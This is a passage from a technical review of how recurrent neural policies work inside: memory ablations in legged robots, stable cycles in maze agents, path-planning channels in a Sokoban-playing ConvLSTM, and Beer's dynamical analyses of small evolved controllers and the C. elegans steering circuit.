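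In the later study, a robot with a sturdy controller still walked when the researchers held all the recurrent units at their average over a stride, though at 1.6 metres per second instead of about 2. Since fragile controllers can also walk without a changing memory, this ability does not distinguish the two kinds.

Memory mattered much more for recovering from a push. To find the cells involved, the researchers pushed 400 robots while silencing eight random cells in each by holding them at their average values. They then added eight more cells at a time until they had silenced all 128. For each cell, they calculated how often robots recovered when it was among those silenced. Silencing just the seven cells that stood out cut recovery from 100 to 3 percent for pushes of 3.5 times body weight, whereas the researchers had to silence nearly all the cells to do as much damage when choosing them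 at random. Recovery also depended on the sensors, and fell to zero when the researchers withheld the reading of sideways velocity.

These percentages apply to pushes at one favourable moment, when the left front and right hind feet touch the ground. Averaged over the whole stride, the intact controller recovered from only 54 percent of pushes of this size. Different cells might matter for recovery from pushes at other moments.

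The experiment located a small set of important cells but did not show what they store. They may store the body's acceleration, which no sensor measures. Rush and colleagues had suggested that the LSTM might encode it. Activation patching could test this. A researcher could push the robot from the left and replace the seven cells' values with those recorded after a push from the right. If the cells encode the direction of the push, the robot should swing out the wrong leg.

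Clearing memory can affect other controllers much more drastically. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, tested a simulated two-legged robot with 3,609 recurrent units. With its memory intact, the robot stayed up for 12 seconds and travelled far enough in 19 of 21 conditions. When they set the hidden state to zero before every step, it failed in all 21 conditions, each time within 1.3 seconds.

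Part of this failure may occur because the reset weakens the signals to the joints, in addition to erasing the past. At each step, a unit in this network keeps a share 1 − α of its activity and adds a share α of a newly calculated value, with α between 0.15 and 0.71 depending on the unit. If that value stays constant, the unit's activity gradually rises to match it. A reset before every step limits the activity to a share α of the value, so a unit with α = 0.15 reaches only 15 percent of it. Holding the units at their averages, as in the ANYmal experiments, would reduce this weakening.

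How much an agent needs its memory also depends on what it can currently sense. In locomotion, *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) held the hidden states of agents with various body shapes at zero for the first 100 steps. The agents performed poorly during that time but then recovered fully. In robot air hockey, *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested a defending robot that sometimes loses track of the puck. When tracking never failed, a memoryless policy saved 90.7 percent of shots, not far below the recurrent policy's 99.6 percent. When tracking failed for 400 milliseconds, clearing the recurrent policy's memory at the start of the failure cut its saves from 96.0 to 50.2 percent.

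Researchers can clear a memory to show that an agent depends on it, or replace it to test what it contains. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) replaced the memory of robot policies with memory from an episode with the opposite target, leaving the current observation unchanged. In all 48 tests of each policy, the robot went to the other episode's target.

### Where the walking rhythm comes from

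In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) conclude that training produced a central pattern generator in an LSTM that controls a 300-dollar four-legged robot, whose motors respond 76 milliseconds after a command. "Central pattern generator" is the name for spinal circuits that keep up a rhythm without sensory feedback. Their conclusion implies that the robot's walking rhythm comes from the network, whereas the rhythm of a controller that can walk without memory may come from the body.

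In a test, the LSTM received observations from its training environment with the joint readings delayed by up to another 320 milliseconds. Its commands kept a rhythm of 5.3 cycles per second, whereas a memoryless network's commands became much weaker and less regular.

This shows that the LSTM tolerates delay, but delayed joint readings still rise and fall with each stride, so a network without its own rhythm could follow them. When the researchers set the joint readings to zero, the LSTM's commands still had a correlation of 0.83 with its normal ones. But the memoryless network had a correlation of 0.70, and it must have taken its rhythm from the remaining inputs, which included its own previous commands. The real robot has a similar loop, because a small model predicts the joint positions from the commands and feeds its predictions back to the LSTM.

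*Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) found that the hidden activity of another walking policy oscillated mainly near the frequency of the foot movements and at twice that frequency. This match could arise whether the network generates the rhythm itself or its inputs drive it. The decisive test, as with the lost plume tracker's cycle, is to hold every input constant and see whether the hidden state keeps circling.

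### Closed loops in mazes and games

Hidden states can also move in cycles in tasks that don't involve walking. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues studied agents in random 10 × 10 mazes, where each agent saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, and in Procgen games, which have computer-generated levels. Some agents learned through policy gradients and others through an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and favours those that improve the score. For memory, the agents used a plain recurrent network, a GRU, or Mamba, a newer design whose memory update is linear in the stored state.

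Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. Reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start but did not reset its hidden state. In the mazes, agents typically explored for about 250 steps before settling on a route. From then on the hidden state also repeated, returning after each episode to within about 0.00001 of its earlier value.

To find out whether the loops are stable, Li, Wu and colleagues ran pairs of almost identical copies of agent and environment. If δ(t) is the distance between their joint states at step t, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator over K steps is the average logarithm of the distance's growth per step. The intermediate distances cancel, which leaves

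λ = (1/K) ln(δ(t+K)/δ(t)).

The study divides by K − 1 instead of K, but this hardly matters because K = 1,000. The copies converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive.

The sign of the indicator λ can depend on the number of steps measured, as the one-unit memory h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) shows. Suppose two copies start 0.001 apart, at 0.1 and 0.101. After three steps they are 0.0039 apart, so λ = ln(3.9)/3, or about 0.46. After six steps, both are close to the stable point at 0.96 and only 0.000094 apart, so λ = ln(0.094)/6, or about −0.39. Over a long horizon, λ can therefore be negative even if a disturbance first grows enough to cause a fall.

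The indicator was consistently negative for trained agents in all three combinations of network and environment tested: a GRU in mazes, a GRU in the game Jumper, and a Mamba network in Jumper. It was positive for networks with random weights.

The negative values are consistent with the walking robot's result, where a shift in the gait neither grew nor faded. That shift could persist because a robot can be slightly ahead in its stride. The maze agent moves in whole squares, and a tiny change to its hidden state leaves its next move unchanged unless two moves have nearly equal scores, so there is no small shift in timing that could persist.

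### Contraction and periodic driving

Li, Wu and colleagues explain the loops by contraction. An update rule F is contracting in a region if each step brings any two hidden states there closer by at least a fixed factor c below 1, whatever the input x:

|F(h, x) − F(h′, x)| ≤ c |h − h′|.

Suppose the input repeats every T steps and the hidden state stays in this region. Over one period, the distance between any two states shrinks to at most cᵀ times its original size. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one state in the region returns to itself after a period, and the paths from all other states converge to its path. The hidden state therefore settles into a cycle of T steps. In the mazes, the input repeats because the agent returns to the start.

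The theorem does not depend on training. Consider a single unit that follows

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t),

with an input that alternates between 1 and 0. From any starting value, the state settles into alternating between 4/3 and 2/3, and its distance from this cycle falls to a quarter with every two steps. If the input stays at 0.5, the state comes to rest at 1. The unit has no rhythm of its own, but with a repeating input it has a stable cycle that survives disturbances. The same objection applies to the trained agents. Any contracting network settles into a cycle when its input repeats, so the cycle may reflect the repeated task and little else.

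The study's random networks answer part of this objection. Their indicators were positive, so repeated episodes do not make every network stable, and training must have made a difference here. But untrained networks also contract if their random weights are small enough, so the result depends on how large the weights were. An untrained agent also rarely repeats a route. Two copies of it can separate because they take different actions and then see different things, even if the network would converge under identical observations. Researchers could remove this difference by feeding the trained agent's recorded observations to random networks with weights of various sizes.

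In another of the study's tests, the researchers started a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states, replayed the observations from one repeated route for 1,000 steps, and kept the states that had settled into a cycle. They found many stable cycles. Most produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have taken the agent off the route and ended the repetition. The researchers call these cycles "ghost orbits".

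A network that contracted everywhere would have had only one cycle for this input. The trained network had many, so its cycle depends on the starting state as well as the repeated observations. The network can therefore hold information that the current loop of observations does not supply. The researchers report that random networks had no closed loops that passed both checks.

They also showed that this information affects behaviour by copying the hidden state of an agent that had settled on a route into an agent at the start of an episode. The second agent settled on a route after about 50 steps instead of 250. The benefit remained when they copied only the directions of activity that best matched the shapes of the routes and randomised the rest, but it disappeared when they randomised only those directions.

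The evidence for contraction along the loop is weaker. The researchers found that every eigenvalue had a negative real part at 50 points on one agent's loop. This is the stability test for continuous time, but the agent updates in discrete steps. If the Jacobian of one step had an eigenvalue of −1.5, the corresponding continuous-time eigenvalue would be −2.5, which passes the test, but a deviation would change sign and grow by half at every step. The researchers also left the observations out of the calculation. The Lyapunov indicator avoids both problems because it follows the agent's actual steps.

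The study also found that agents with similar routes had similar cycles. Across pairs of routes, the distance between routes and the distance between cycles had a correlation of 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes and 0.75 for GRU agents in Jumper. Periodic driving could produce much of this match, because agents on similar routes receive similar observations. As a control, the researchers constructed random hidden states that led to the same actions and found a much weaker match. But they generated these states from noise instead of feeding the observations through a network, so the control does not show what an untrained but contracting network would do.

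### What changing tasks would test

Contraction does not require repetition, so a test with changing tasks could distinguish it from the cycle. Researchers could record observations from many different mazes and replay them in the same random order to two copies of a network that start from different hidden states. If the network is contracting, the copies will converge on the same path, even if that path never repeats. In the unit with the factor 0.5, the distance between two copies halves at each step for any input sequence, and a cycle appears only if the sequence repeats. If the copies of the trained network stayed apart, they would be retaining different memories despite identical input.

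Recovery may be slower and less complete when tasks are less repetitive. In the study's Bossfight and Bigfish games, where enemies, projectiles or other fish keep moving, disturbed hidden states took much longer to return to a regular pattern, and in some levels they returned only partly. The study leaves tasks without repeated episodes for future work.

Results from other trained agents suggest that convergence will not always carry over to continuous movement. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents, the long-run counterpart of the indicator, in simulated control tasks. In every task with a walking or running body, all three training methods produced controllers with a positive largest exponent, so tiny differences in the starting state grew. The sum of the exponents was negative, so a small cloud of starting states shrinks in volume while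 stretching in at least one direction.

When the exponent is positive, two walkers that start almost identically may end up at different points in their strides while both stay upright. A negative exponent describes only the response to tiny disturbances, so it cannot predict how large a push the robot will survive. Finding that limit requires push tests like those on ANYmal, or a map of the joint states from which the robot recovers.

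Changing the goal within a trial would test whether strong contraction makes an agent slow to adapt. An agent that returns to its old route after every disturbance may also return to it when the goal has moved. The agent can find the new goal only if its observations push the hidden state out of the old cycle's region of attraction. Researchers could count the failed attempts before this happens and compare the counts between agents with more and less negative indicators.

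## Planning in Sokoban: a recurrent agent explained channel by channel

An agent playing the puzzle game Sokoban has to solve a different level in each episode, whereas the maze agents kept repeating one maze. The Sokoban agent walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push a box by walking into it but cannot pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level impossible to solve, and this may only become apparent many moves later.

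Most of this research uses Boxoban, a collection of 10 × 10 levels with four boxes and four targets. Its "medium" and "hard" sets consist of levels that earlier trained networks repeatedly failed to solve. The agent sees the whole board at every step.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state is made up of channels, which are grids with one value per board square. It computes the new values at each square from the 3 × 3 block around that square.

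The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, so the hidden state consists of 96 maps of the board. The network was trained only on reward and solved 99 percent of test levels from the easiest set.

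### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the networks kept receiving the same board. The DRC networks then solved about 5 percent more of the medium levels. A network with ordinary LSTM layers, which have no grid structure, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six extra steps raised its solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the underlying figures for the same network, whose solve rate rose from 76.6 to 81.3 percent on medium levels and from 42.8 to 49.7 percent on hard ones. The 2025 paper gives the number of repeated observations as ten in its introduction but six in its results table.

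The repeated board contains no new information, so the improvement must come from further computation on the hidden state. A network without memory would respond to every copy of the board in the same way. The improvement is evidence of planning but not proof, because the network might need a few steps to move away from its blank starting state.

The pattern of gains is evidence that the agent plans. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extra steps helped more in levels with longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

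The agent also sometimes gained time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. The circles mattered mainly because they took time. When the researchers replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

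### Decoding the planned moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tried to read future moves from the hidden state of another DRC(3,3) to find out what the network computes in that time. For each square, one linear decoder predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. Each decoder used only one layer's 32 values at that square. These decoders did far better than decoders given the board itself, and adding the surrounding squares helped little. The network therefore stores its plan for a square at the matching position in its hidden state.

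To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues changed it in levels they built with a short route and a long one. They added the decoder's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the intervention succeeded in 56, 73 and 81 percent of levels in the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4 percent for random vectors.

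The researchers repeated the "never" intervention at every step, so the test shows that these activations steer the agent, but not that an altered plan lasts once the intervention stops. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed an inferior plan on the network in standard hard levels. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plan at each tick and inferred that the agent searches from both ends. Some chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and others grew backward from targets, often several at once. If a chain ran into an obstacle, a longer route sometimes replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the decoded plan came to match its later behaviour more closely over the 15 extra ticks. The drawings do not show which weights make the chains grow.

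### A map for each direction

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the chains to the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found they could read much of the plan from them without training a decoder.

| Type of channel | Number | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
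| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move, at its own square (4) or across the whole board (4) |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, in some cases boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three types, 59 channels in all, are called "path channels". In a box-right channel, for example, a strong value at a square means that a box on that square will go right. In some channels, these strong values are negative rather than positive. Many maps are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers corrected these shifts before comparing the maps.

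Several channels represent the same direction, partly because they cover different times. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. At first, the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel at that square, while a long-term channel holds the later move. Once the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term down channel.

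The location of this memory within the LSTM is unexpected. At each tick, an LSTM layer updates a stored value c and an output h:

c(n) = f · c(n−1) + i · j

h(n) = o · tanh(c(n)).

Here f, i, j and o are gates that the layer calculates from its inputs, including the previous h. Replacing h with its average at the start of every move left the network unable to solve any level, whereas doing the same to c lowered its performance by only 21 percent. Most of the plan therefore passes from move to move through h and the recurrent weights applied to it, even though textbooks usually describe c as the long-term memory.

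### How a path grows, stops and wins

A path begins with the image of the board. Weights from the image to the path channels mark a few squares ahead of each box and a few squares leading up to each target.

The recurrent weights then lengthen these fragments. A 3 × 3 set of weights, called a kernel, can copy a value from a neighbouring square if its largest weight is on that neighbour. In the box-right channels, a forward kernel copies activity one square to the right and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Other kernels make turns by copying activity from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

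Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that stop a path from running past them. The kernels that extend a path can also carry a negative value back along it. This weakens a path that has hit a wall and lets an alternative grow. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

Two routes may also involve different directions for the same box. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reinforce themselves and inhibit one another, so the stronger direction soon suppresses the weaker one. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so they can hold plans for later.

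To turn the plan into a move, the network copies box pushes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. These channels also extend paths from the agent to the box. Four channels then pick out the move at the agent's square, and four more spread it across the board for the final layers to use. After the move, the new image adds values of the opposite sign at the new positions, which removes the completed step from the plan.

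### A small board by hand

The board below has solid walls all round.

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | | | |
| 2 | agent | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | target |

The box has to go right twice and then down. Pushing it down first would make the level unsolvable, because the box would be stuck at b3, where walls below and to the right prevent the agent from pushing it up or left.

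A toy version of the network's rule can find the solution. It keeps one number for each possible push. The two candidate pushes of the box, right and down from b2, start at 0.5. The push down from d2 onto the target starts at 1. Every push into a wall is fixed at −1, and all others start at 0.

At each update, a push's value is set to its starting value plus two contributions, one from the pushes that could follow it and one from those that could come before it. Each contribution is the largest value in its group, after halving the values of pushes in a different direction from the push being updated. Values don't spread past the box or the target, and none can exceed 1.

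| Push | Start | After one update | After two updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right from b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Down from b2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from c2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Down from d2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, the push right from c2 receives 0.5 from the box's side and 0.5 from the target's side, so the two chains have met. The value of the push down from b2 drops to zero because either push that could follow it would hit a wall. After two updates, the three pushes in the solution each have a value of 1, and further updates don't change the table. The agent pushes right twice, walks round through c1 to d1, and pushes down.

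If the −1 on the push from b3 into the wall at c3 becomes +1, the push down from b2 rises to 1 and ties with the correct push, so the toy plan now includes a route through the wall. In the real network, gates and mutual inhibition do roughly what taking the largest contribution does in the toy.

### Testing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues made the same change to the real network on a 20 × 20 level with a dead end. When they turned the negative values near the wall positive, the network failed to backtrack and planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test at suitable moments in 512 levels. The change stopped a neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85 percent of cases for long-term channels and 49 percent for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower partly because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as the competition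 between directions.

To test that competition, they built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels. Both routes then stayed active, whereas normally one suppresses the other within a few steps.

In a broader test, they erased what chosen channels had carried over from earlier computation but let the network recompute those channels from the board and the remaining channels. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The network still solved many levels without its stored path, presumably because it could rebuild enough of the plan within a few ticks.

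The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3 percent of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2 percent for the agent-movement channels, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 percent for the decoders from the 2024 study. The improvement for boxes is within the margins of error. Editing the channels that spread the next action across the board worked in 99.7 percent of cases, but these channels feed the final layers almost directly, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

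If paths compete as described, the network should prefer whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. For the most informative test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, it chose the shorter. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the network normally prefers short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete.

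Whether this mechanism counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value that the network assigned to each complete plan and did not find one, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search by comparing plans. The circuit identified later may explain why they found no such value. Activity in the path channels acts somewhat like a value, but the network uses it to compare directions at a single square, not whole plans. The 2025 study goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. The evidence for the planning mechanism is much stronger than the evidence for a separate goal.

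The explanation has gaps. About a fifth of the channels have no label. The researchers cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. The clean extension pattern is an average over many kernels, and most individual kernels deviate from it, often by a shift or an additional square or two.

No single number measures how much of the network's behaviour is explained, because the tests cover different parts of the mechanism. A stricter test would be to write the whole described algorithm as a program, run it on new levels and count how often it chooses the same move as the network.

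### Why the circuit was readable

Much of this analysis was possible because each channel is a map of the board, which a researcher can lay over the level to see where the channel is active. In the plume tracker, by contrast, the order of the 64 units has no meaning.

Convolution also greatly reduces the number of weights to interpret. A kernel linking two channels has nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer linking two 10 × 10 maps would have 10,000. The same nine weights apply at every square, so once researchers have found the kernel that extends a path to the right, they don't need to look for it again elsewhere on the board.

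The task also makes the agent easier to analyze. Moves are discrete, so a plan is a short list of directions, and researchers can count how often the agent takes the intended move. The observation is complete, current and free of noise, so the network does not need memory to estimate a hidden velocity or compensate for delay, and can use it to continue an unfinished computation. The same approach would be harder to apply to the walking robot, whose commands vary continuously and whose LSTM has no spatial layout.

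### What a dynamical description would add

While the agent waits, the board does not change and the network applies the same update rule to its hidden state at every step. Fixed-point analysis requires these conditions, but the studies of the DRC do not search for fixed points or measure their stability. They describe the plan's settling as a sequence of local operations.

The competition between directions shows what the other approach could contribute. Let x and y be the activities for "down" and "right" at one square, each reinforcing itself and inhibiting the other:

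x(t+1) = tanh(1.2x(t) − 0.8y(t))

y(t+1) = tanh(1.2y(t) − 0.8x(t)).

The tie at x = y = 0 is a saddle. At each update, a small difference between x and y doubles, while their average shrinks to 40 percent of its previous value. If y starts as the opposite of x, x follows the rule of the one-unit memory, tanh(2x). It passes 0.5 in three updates from a start at 0.1, and in six from 0.01. We can tell from the circuit diagram that one direction will win, and use the eigenvalue to estimate how long a near-tie will last. If the DRC behaves similarly, it should need more waiting time on levels with nearly equal routes, which researchers could test.

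Failures on large boards also have a natural dynamical explanation, which is that the activity representing a path weakens as the path gets longer. The DRC's final layers fit only 10 × 10 boards, but it can run on larger ones if a simple readout replaces those layers. It solved zigzag corridors up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones however long it waited. On a 40 × 40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the path fade after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept, for example, 90 percent of the activity, only about 21 percent would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise this factor from 0.9 to 1.08, and the signal would grow until the gates limited it.

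When the researchers multiplied the main recurrent weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and the 40 × 40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on that level got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically. They found the useful range of factors by trial, but an analysis of how disturbances grow along a path might predict its limits.

Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, come closest to a dynamical treatment of the same puzzle, though with a different network. Their agent applies one transformer block to the board repeatedly until two successive updates give nearly the same action probabilities, and it keeps no memory between moves. In levels it solved, the average number of repetitions rose from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, the number of repetitions had no clear relation to the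 number of pushes remaining.

Rusch and colleagues also decoded future pushes of the best solution. Between the first and sixteenth repetition, accuracy rose from 50 to 75 percent for the next push but only from 27 to 30 percent for the sixteenth push ahead, so repetition mostly improved the near part of the plan. The stopping rule depends only on the action probabilities, so the hidden state may still be changing when the agent moves. They did not test whether the state returns after a disturbance.

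*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), which concerns puzzle-solving networks rather than agents, points out that a wrong solution can also be a stable state, which it calls a spurious fixed point. Such states could explain why waiting helps the DRC on some levels and not on others. To test this, researchers could let the network settle on a level that it fails, displace the hidden state slightly, and see whether the same bad plan returns, which would mean that more time will not help.

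Once the agent starts walking, the board changes at every step, and the plan has to remain usable. *HRM-Agent* (2025) measured how a maze agent's recurrent state approached its final value at each move, and found signs that an agent could reuse earlier computation if it kept its state between moves.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from new Sokoban agents that process each observation only once. With the largest computing budget, two-layer agents solved 98.5 percent of levels if they carried their state from move to move, and 52.9 percent if they were trained without doing so. The decoding method of Bush and colleagues showed that a four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but that a two-layer agent caught up within a few moves. The shallower network seems to finish planning as it moves.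 Because this comparison relies on decoding alone, researchers could test it by clearing the two-layer agent's state after its first few moves and checking whether it then makes more fatal pushes than the four-layer agent does after the same treatment.

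## Small controllers analysed neuron by neuron

About a fifth of the channels in the Sokoban network still have no label. In a controller with only a dozen or so neurons, researchers can try to account for all of them. Randall Beer did this for simulated agents produced by an evolutionary search. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) examines one of these agents in detail.

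### An agent that catches circles

The agent has a round body 30 units wide and moves left or right while an object falls towards it. It should catch circles 30 units wide and avoid diamonds about 42 units wide. It senses the object with seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray excites a sensory neuron more strongly the closer the object is. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which are all connected to one another and drive two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor outputs sets the agent's velocity.

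Each neuron follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and Iᵢ is the input from a ray, if there is one. The function σ turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The gain g sets how steeply the output rises, and the bias θ sets where it rises. A neuron with a larger time constant τ responds more slowly to its inputs.

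The search scored agents by their distance from the object when it landed. The best one averaged 97 percent over 10,000 random falls. It first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it, and then settles under a circle or moves away from a diamond. Beer varied the objects' shapes and found that the agent relies mainly on width. It caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, but it also caught many about 40 units wide.

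### The coupled system

The agent and the object together have 16 variables: the 14 neuron states, the object's height y and its horizontal distance x from the agent. This system has no fixed points or limit cycles, because the object never stops falling. Beer therefore studied whole trajectories, plotting x, y and the output of interneuron 9.

Objects that start on the left and on the right produce two bundles of trajectories, which wind around each other as the agent scans. With a circle, the bundles cross three times and then merge on the midline, so the agent stays under the object. With wider objects, the bundles cross earlier and then separate instead of merging. At a width of about 40, however, they merge at the third crossing, which explains the unexpected catches.

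Beer predicted that even wider objects would make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Tests with diamonds up to 100 units wide confirmed this. The agent caught some diamonds between about 48 and 55 units wide, and caught more and more of them as width increased from about 59 units. This pattern would be hard to see in the weights, but the plot that revealed it doesn't show why width makes the bundles unwind.

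### The agent and its environment as two subsystems

To explain the unwinding, Beer held an object at one position until the network settled. With constant input, it always settled at a fixed point, which gave the agent a steady velocity. Repeating this for every position produced a map of these velocities for each shape. At many positions, the agent moves to centre the object. It comes to rest in a region where the object is close and near the midline, and it moves away in regions around the lower part of that region.

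In a real fall, the agent never quite reaches the velocities on the map because its neurons lag behind the changing input. A toy version shows how this lag produces scanning. Suppose the map gives a velocity of −kx, where x is the object's distance from the midline, and the actual velocity v approaches that value with time constant τ:

dx/dt = v, τ dv/dt = −v − kx.

The eigenvalues are (−1 ± √(1 − 4kτ))/(2τ), so x swings past the midline if kτ is above 1/4. With k = τ = 1 and no initial velocity, it overshoots by 16 percent of its starting distance, and reducing τ to 0.1 eliminates the overshoot. In the real agent, shortening the interneurons' time constants sharply reduced performance.

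The map also explains why width matters. The resting region begins where the object blocks the five central rays, the outermost of which are 10 degrees from vertical. An object of width w blocks them at a height of about (w/2)/tan 10°, which is 85 units for a width of 30 and 120 units for a diamond 42 units wide. The regions that push the agent away also expand upward, so they turn it away from a diamond before it can come to rest. Beer used this geometry to predict fairly accurately the widths at which the extra catches would begin.

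The agent doesn't make its decision at a single moment. When Beer switched a circle to a diamond during the fall, the outcome depended on the exact time of the switch until very late in the fall. On the two-subsystem account, the switch replaces one velocity map with another while the neurons keep their current states, so the same switch can lead to a catch at one moment and an escape at another.

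### What the neurons add

Beer traced the resting region to the connections from the sensory neurons. When the five central rays or all seven are blocked, inhibition outweighs excitation in the four main interneurons. These interneurons fall silent, and the two motor neurons then balance each other.

The interneurons also inhibit one another, so usually only one is active at a time. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. During the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts interneuron 9 off. Beer predicted that briefly cutting the connection from 12 to 9 at this point would let the agent overshoot. The agent did overshoot, and it then avoided circles that it would normally have caught. The velocity map could show that the agent stops here, but it could not identify the connection that stops it.

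The fifth interneuron, number 10, is mostly inactive, and Beer left it out of the rest of the analysis. Removing it barely affected how well the agent avoided diamonds but reduced its score for circles from 95.1 to 88.8 percent, more than doubling the shortfall from a perfect score. A mostly inactive neuron can therefore still matter at one moment in a task.

Beer found no circle detector, no activity that stood for the object's width, and nothing in the network that corresponded to the decision. He doubted that "representation" was a useful term for this network. A decoder might still recover the width from the interneurons, but that alone would not show that the agent uses it.

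### Many circuits for one worm

In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) applied the same approach to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. As it crawls, the worm sweeps its head from side to side and gradually turns towards higher concentrations of salt. Biologists had mapped the connections between its neurons, but mostly did not know which connections were excitatory or how strong they were.

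Izquierdo and Beer searched the map for the shortest well-connected paths from the salt sensors to the neurons that bend the neck. This left ten neurons: two ASE sensory neurons, a pair each of AIY and AIZ interneurons, and four SMB motor neurons. They then ran 100 evolutionary searches for the missing values. Seventeen searches failed to produce efficient steering, and 27 produced high-performing networks, which they compared.

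In the best network, one sensory neuron responds to rising salt and the other to falling salt. Their signals pass through AIY and AIZ to the motor neurons, which also receive the rhythm of the head sweeps, so the upper and lower motor neurons of a pair are sensitive at different times. A rise in salt reduces the difference between them and makes the next bend shallower, while a fall makes it sharper. If salt rises during a sweep to one side, the next bend to the other side is shallower, and the worm turns towards the salt.

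All 27 networks bent the neck according to this rule, but their parameters varied widely and their AIY neurons played different roles. Of the 54 AIY cells, 26 distinguished rises from falls, 12 responded to both without distinguishing them, 10 responded to only one of the two, and 6 responded to neither. Silencing either AIZ cell impaired steering in every network. Silencing one AIY cell severely impaired steering in most networks, but a few could still steer.

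Knowing the connections is therefore not enough to work out what each neuron does. Even different combinations of excitation and inhibition can pass on the same signal. Three connections link a sensory neuron to a motor neuron, which gives eight possible combinations. Four pass on a rise as a rise, and the other four turn it into a fall. Izquierdo and Beer proposed silencing individual AIY cells in living worms to find out which kind of solution the animal uses.

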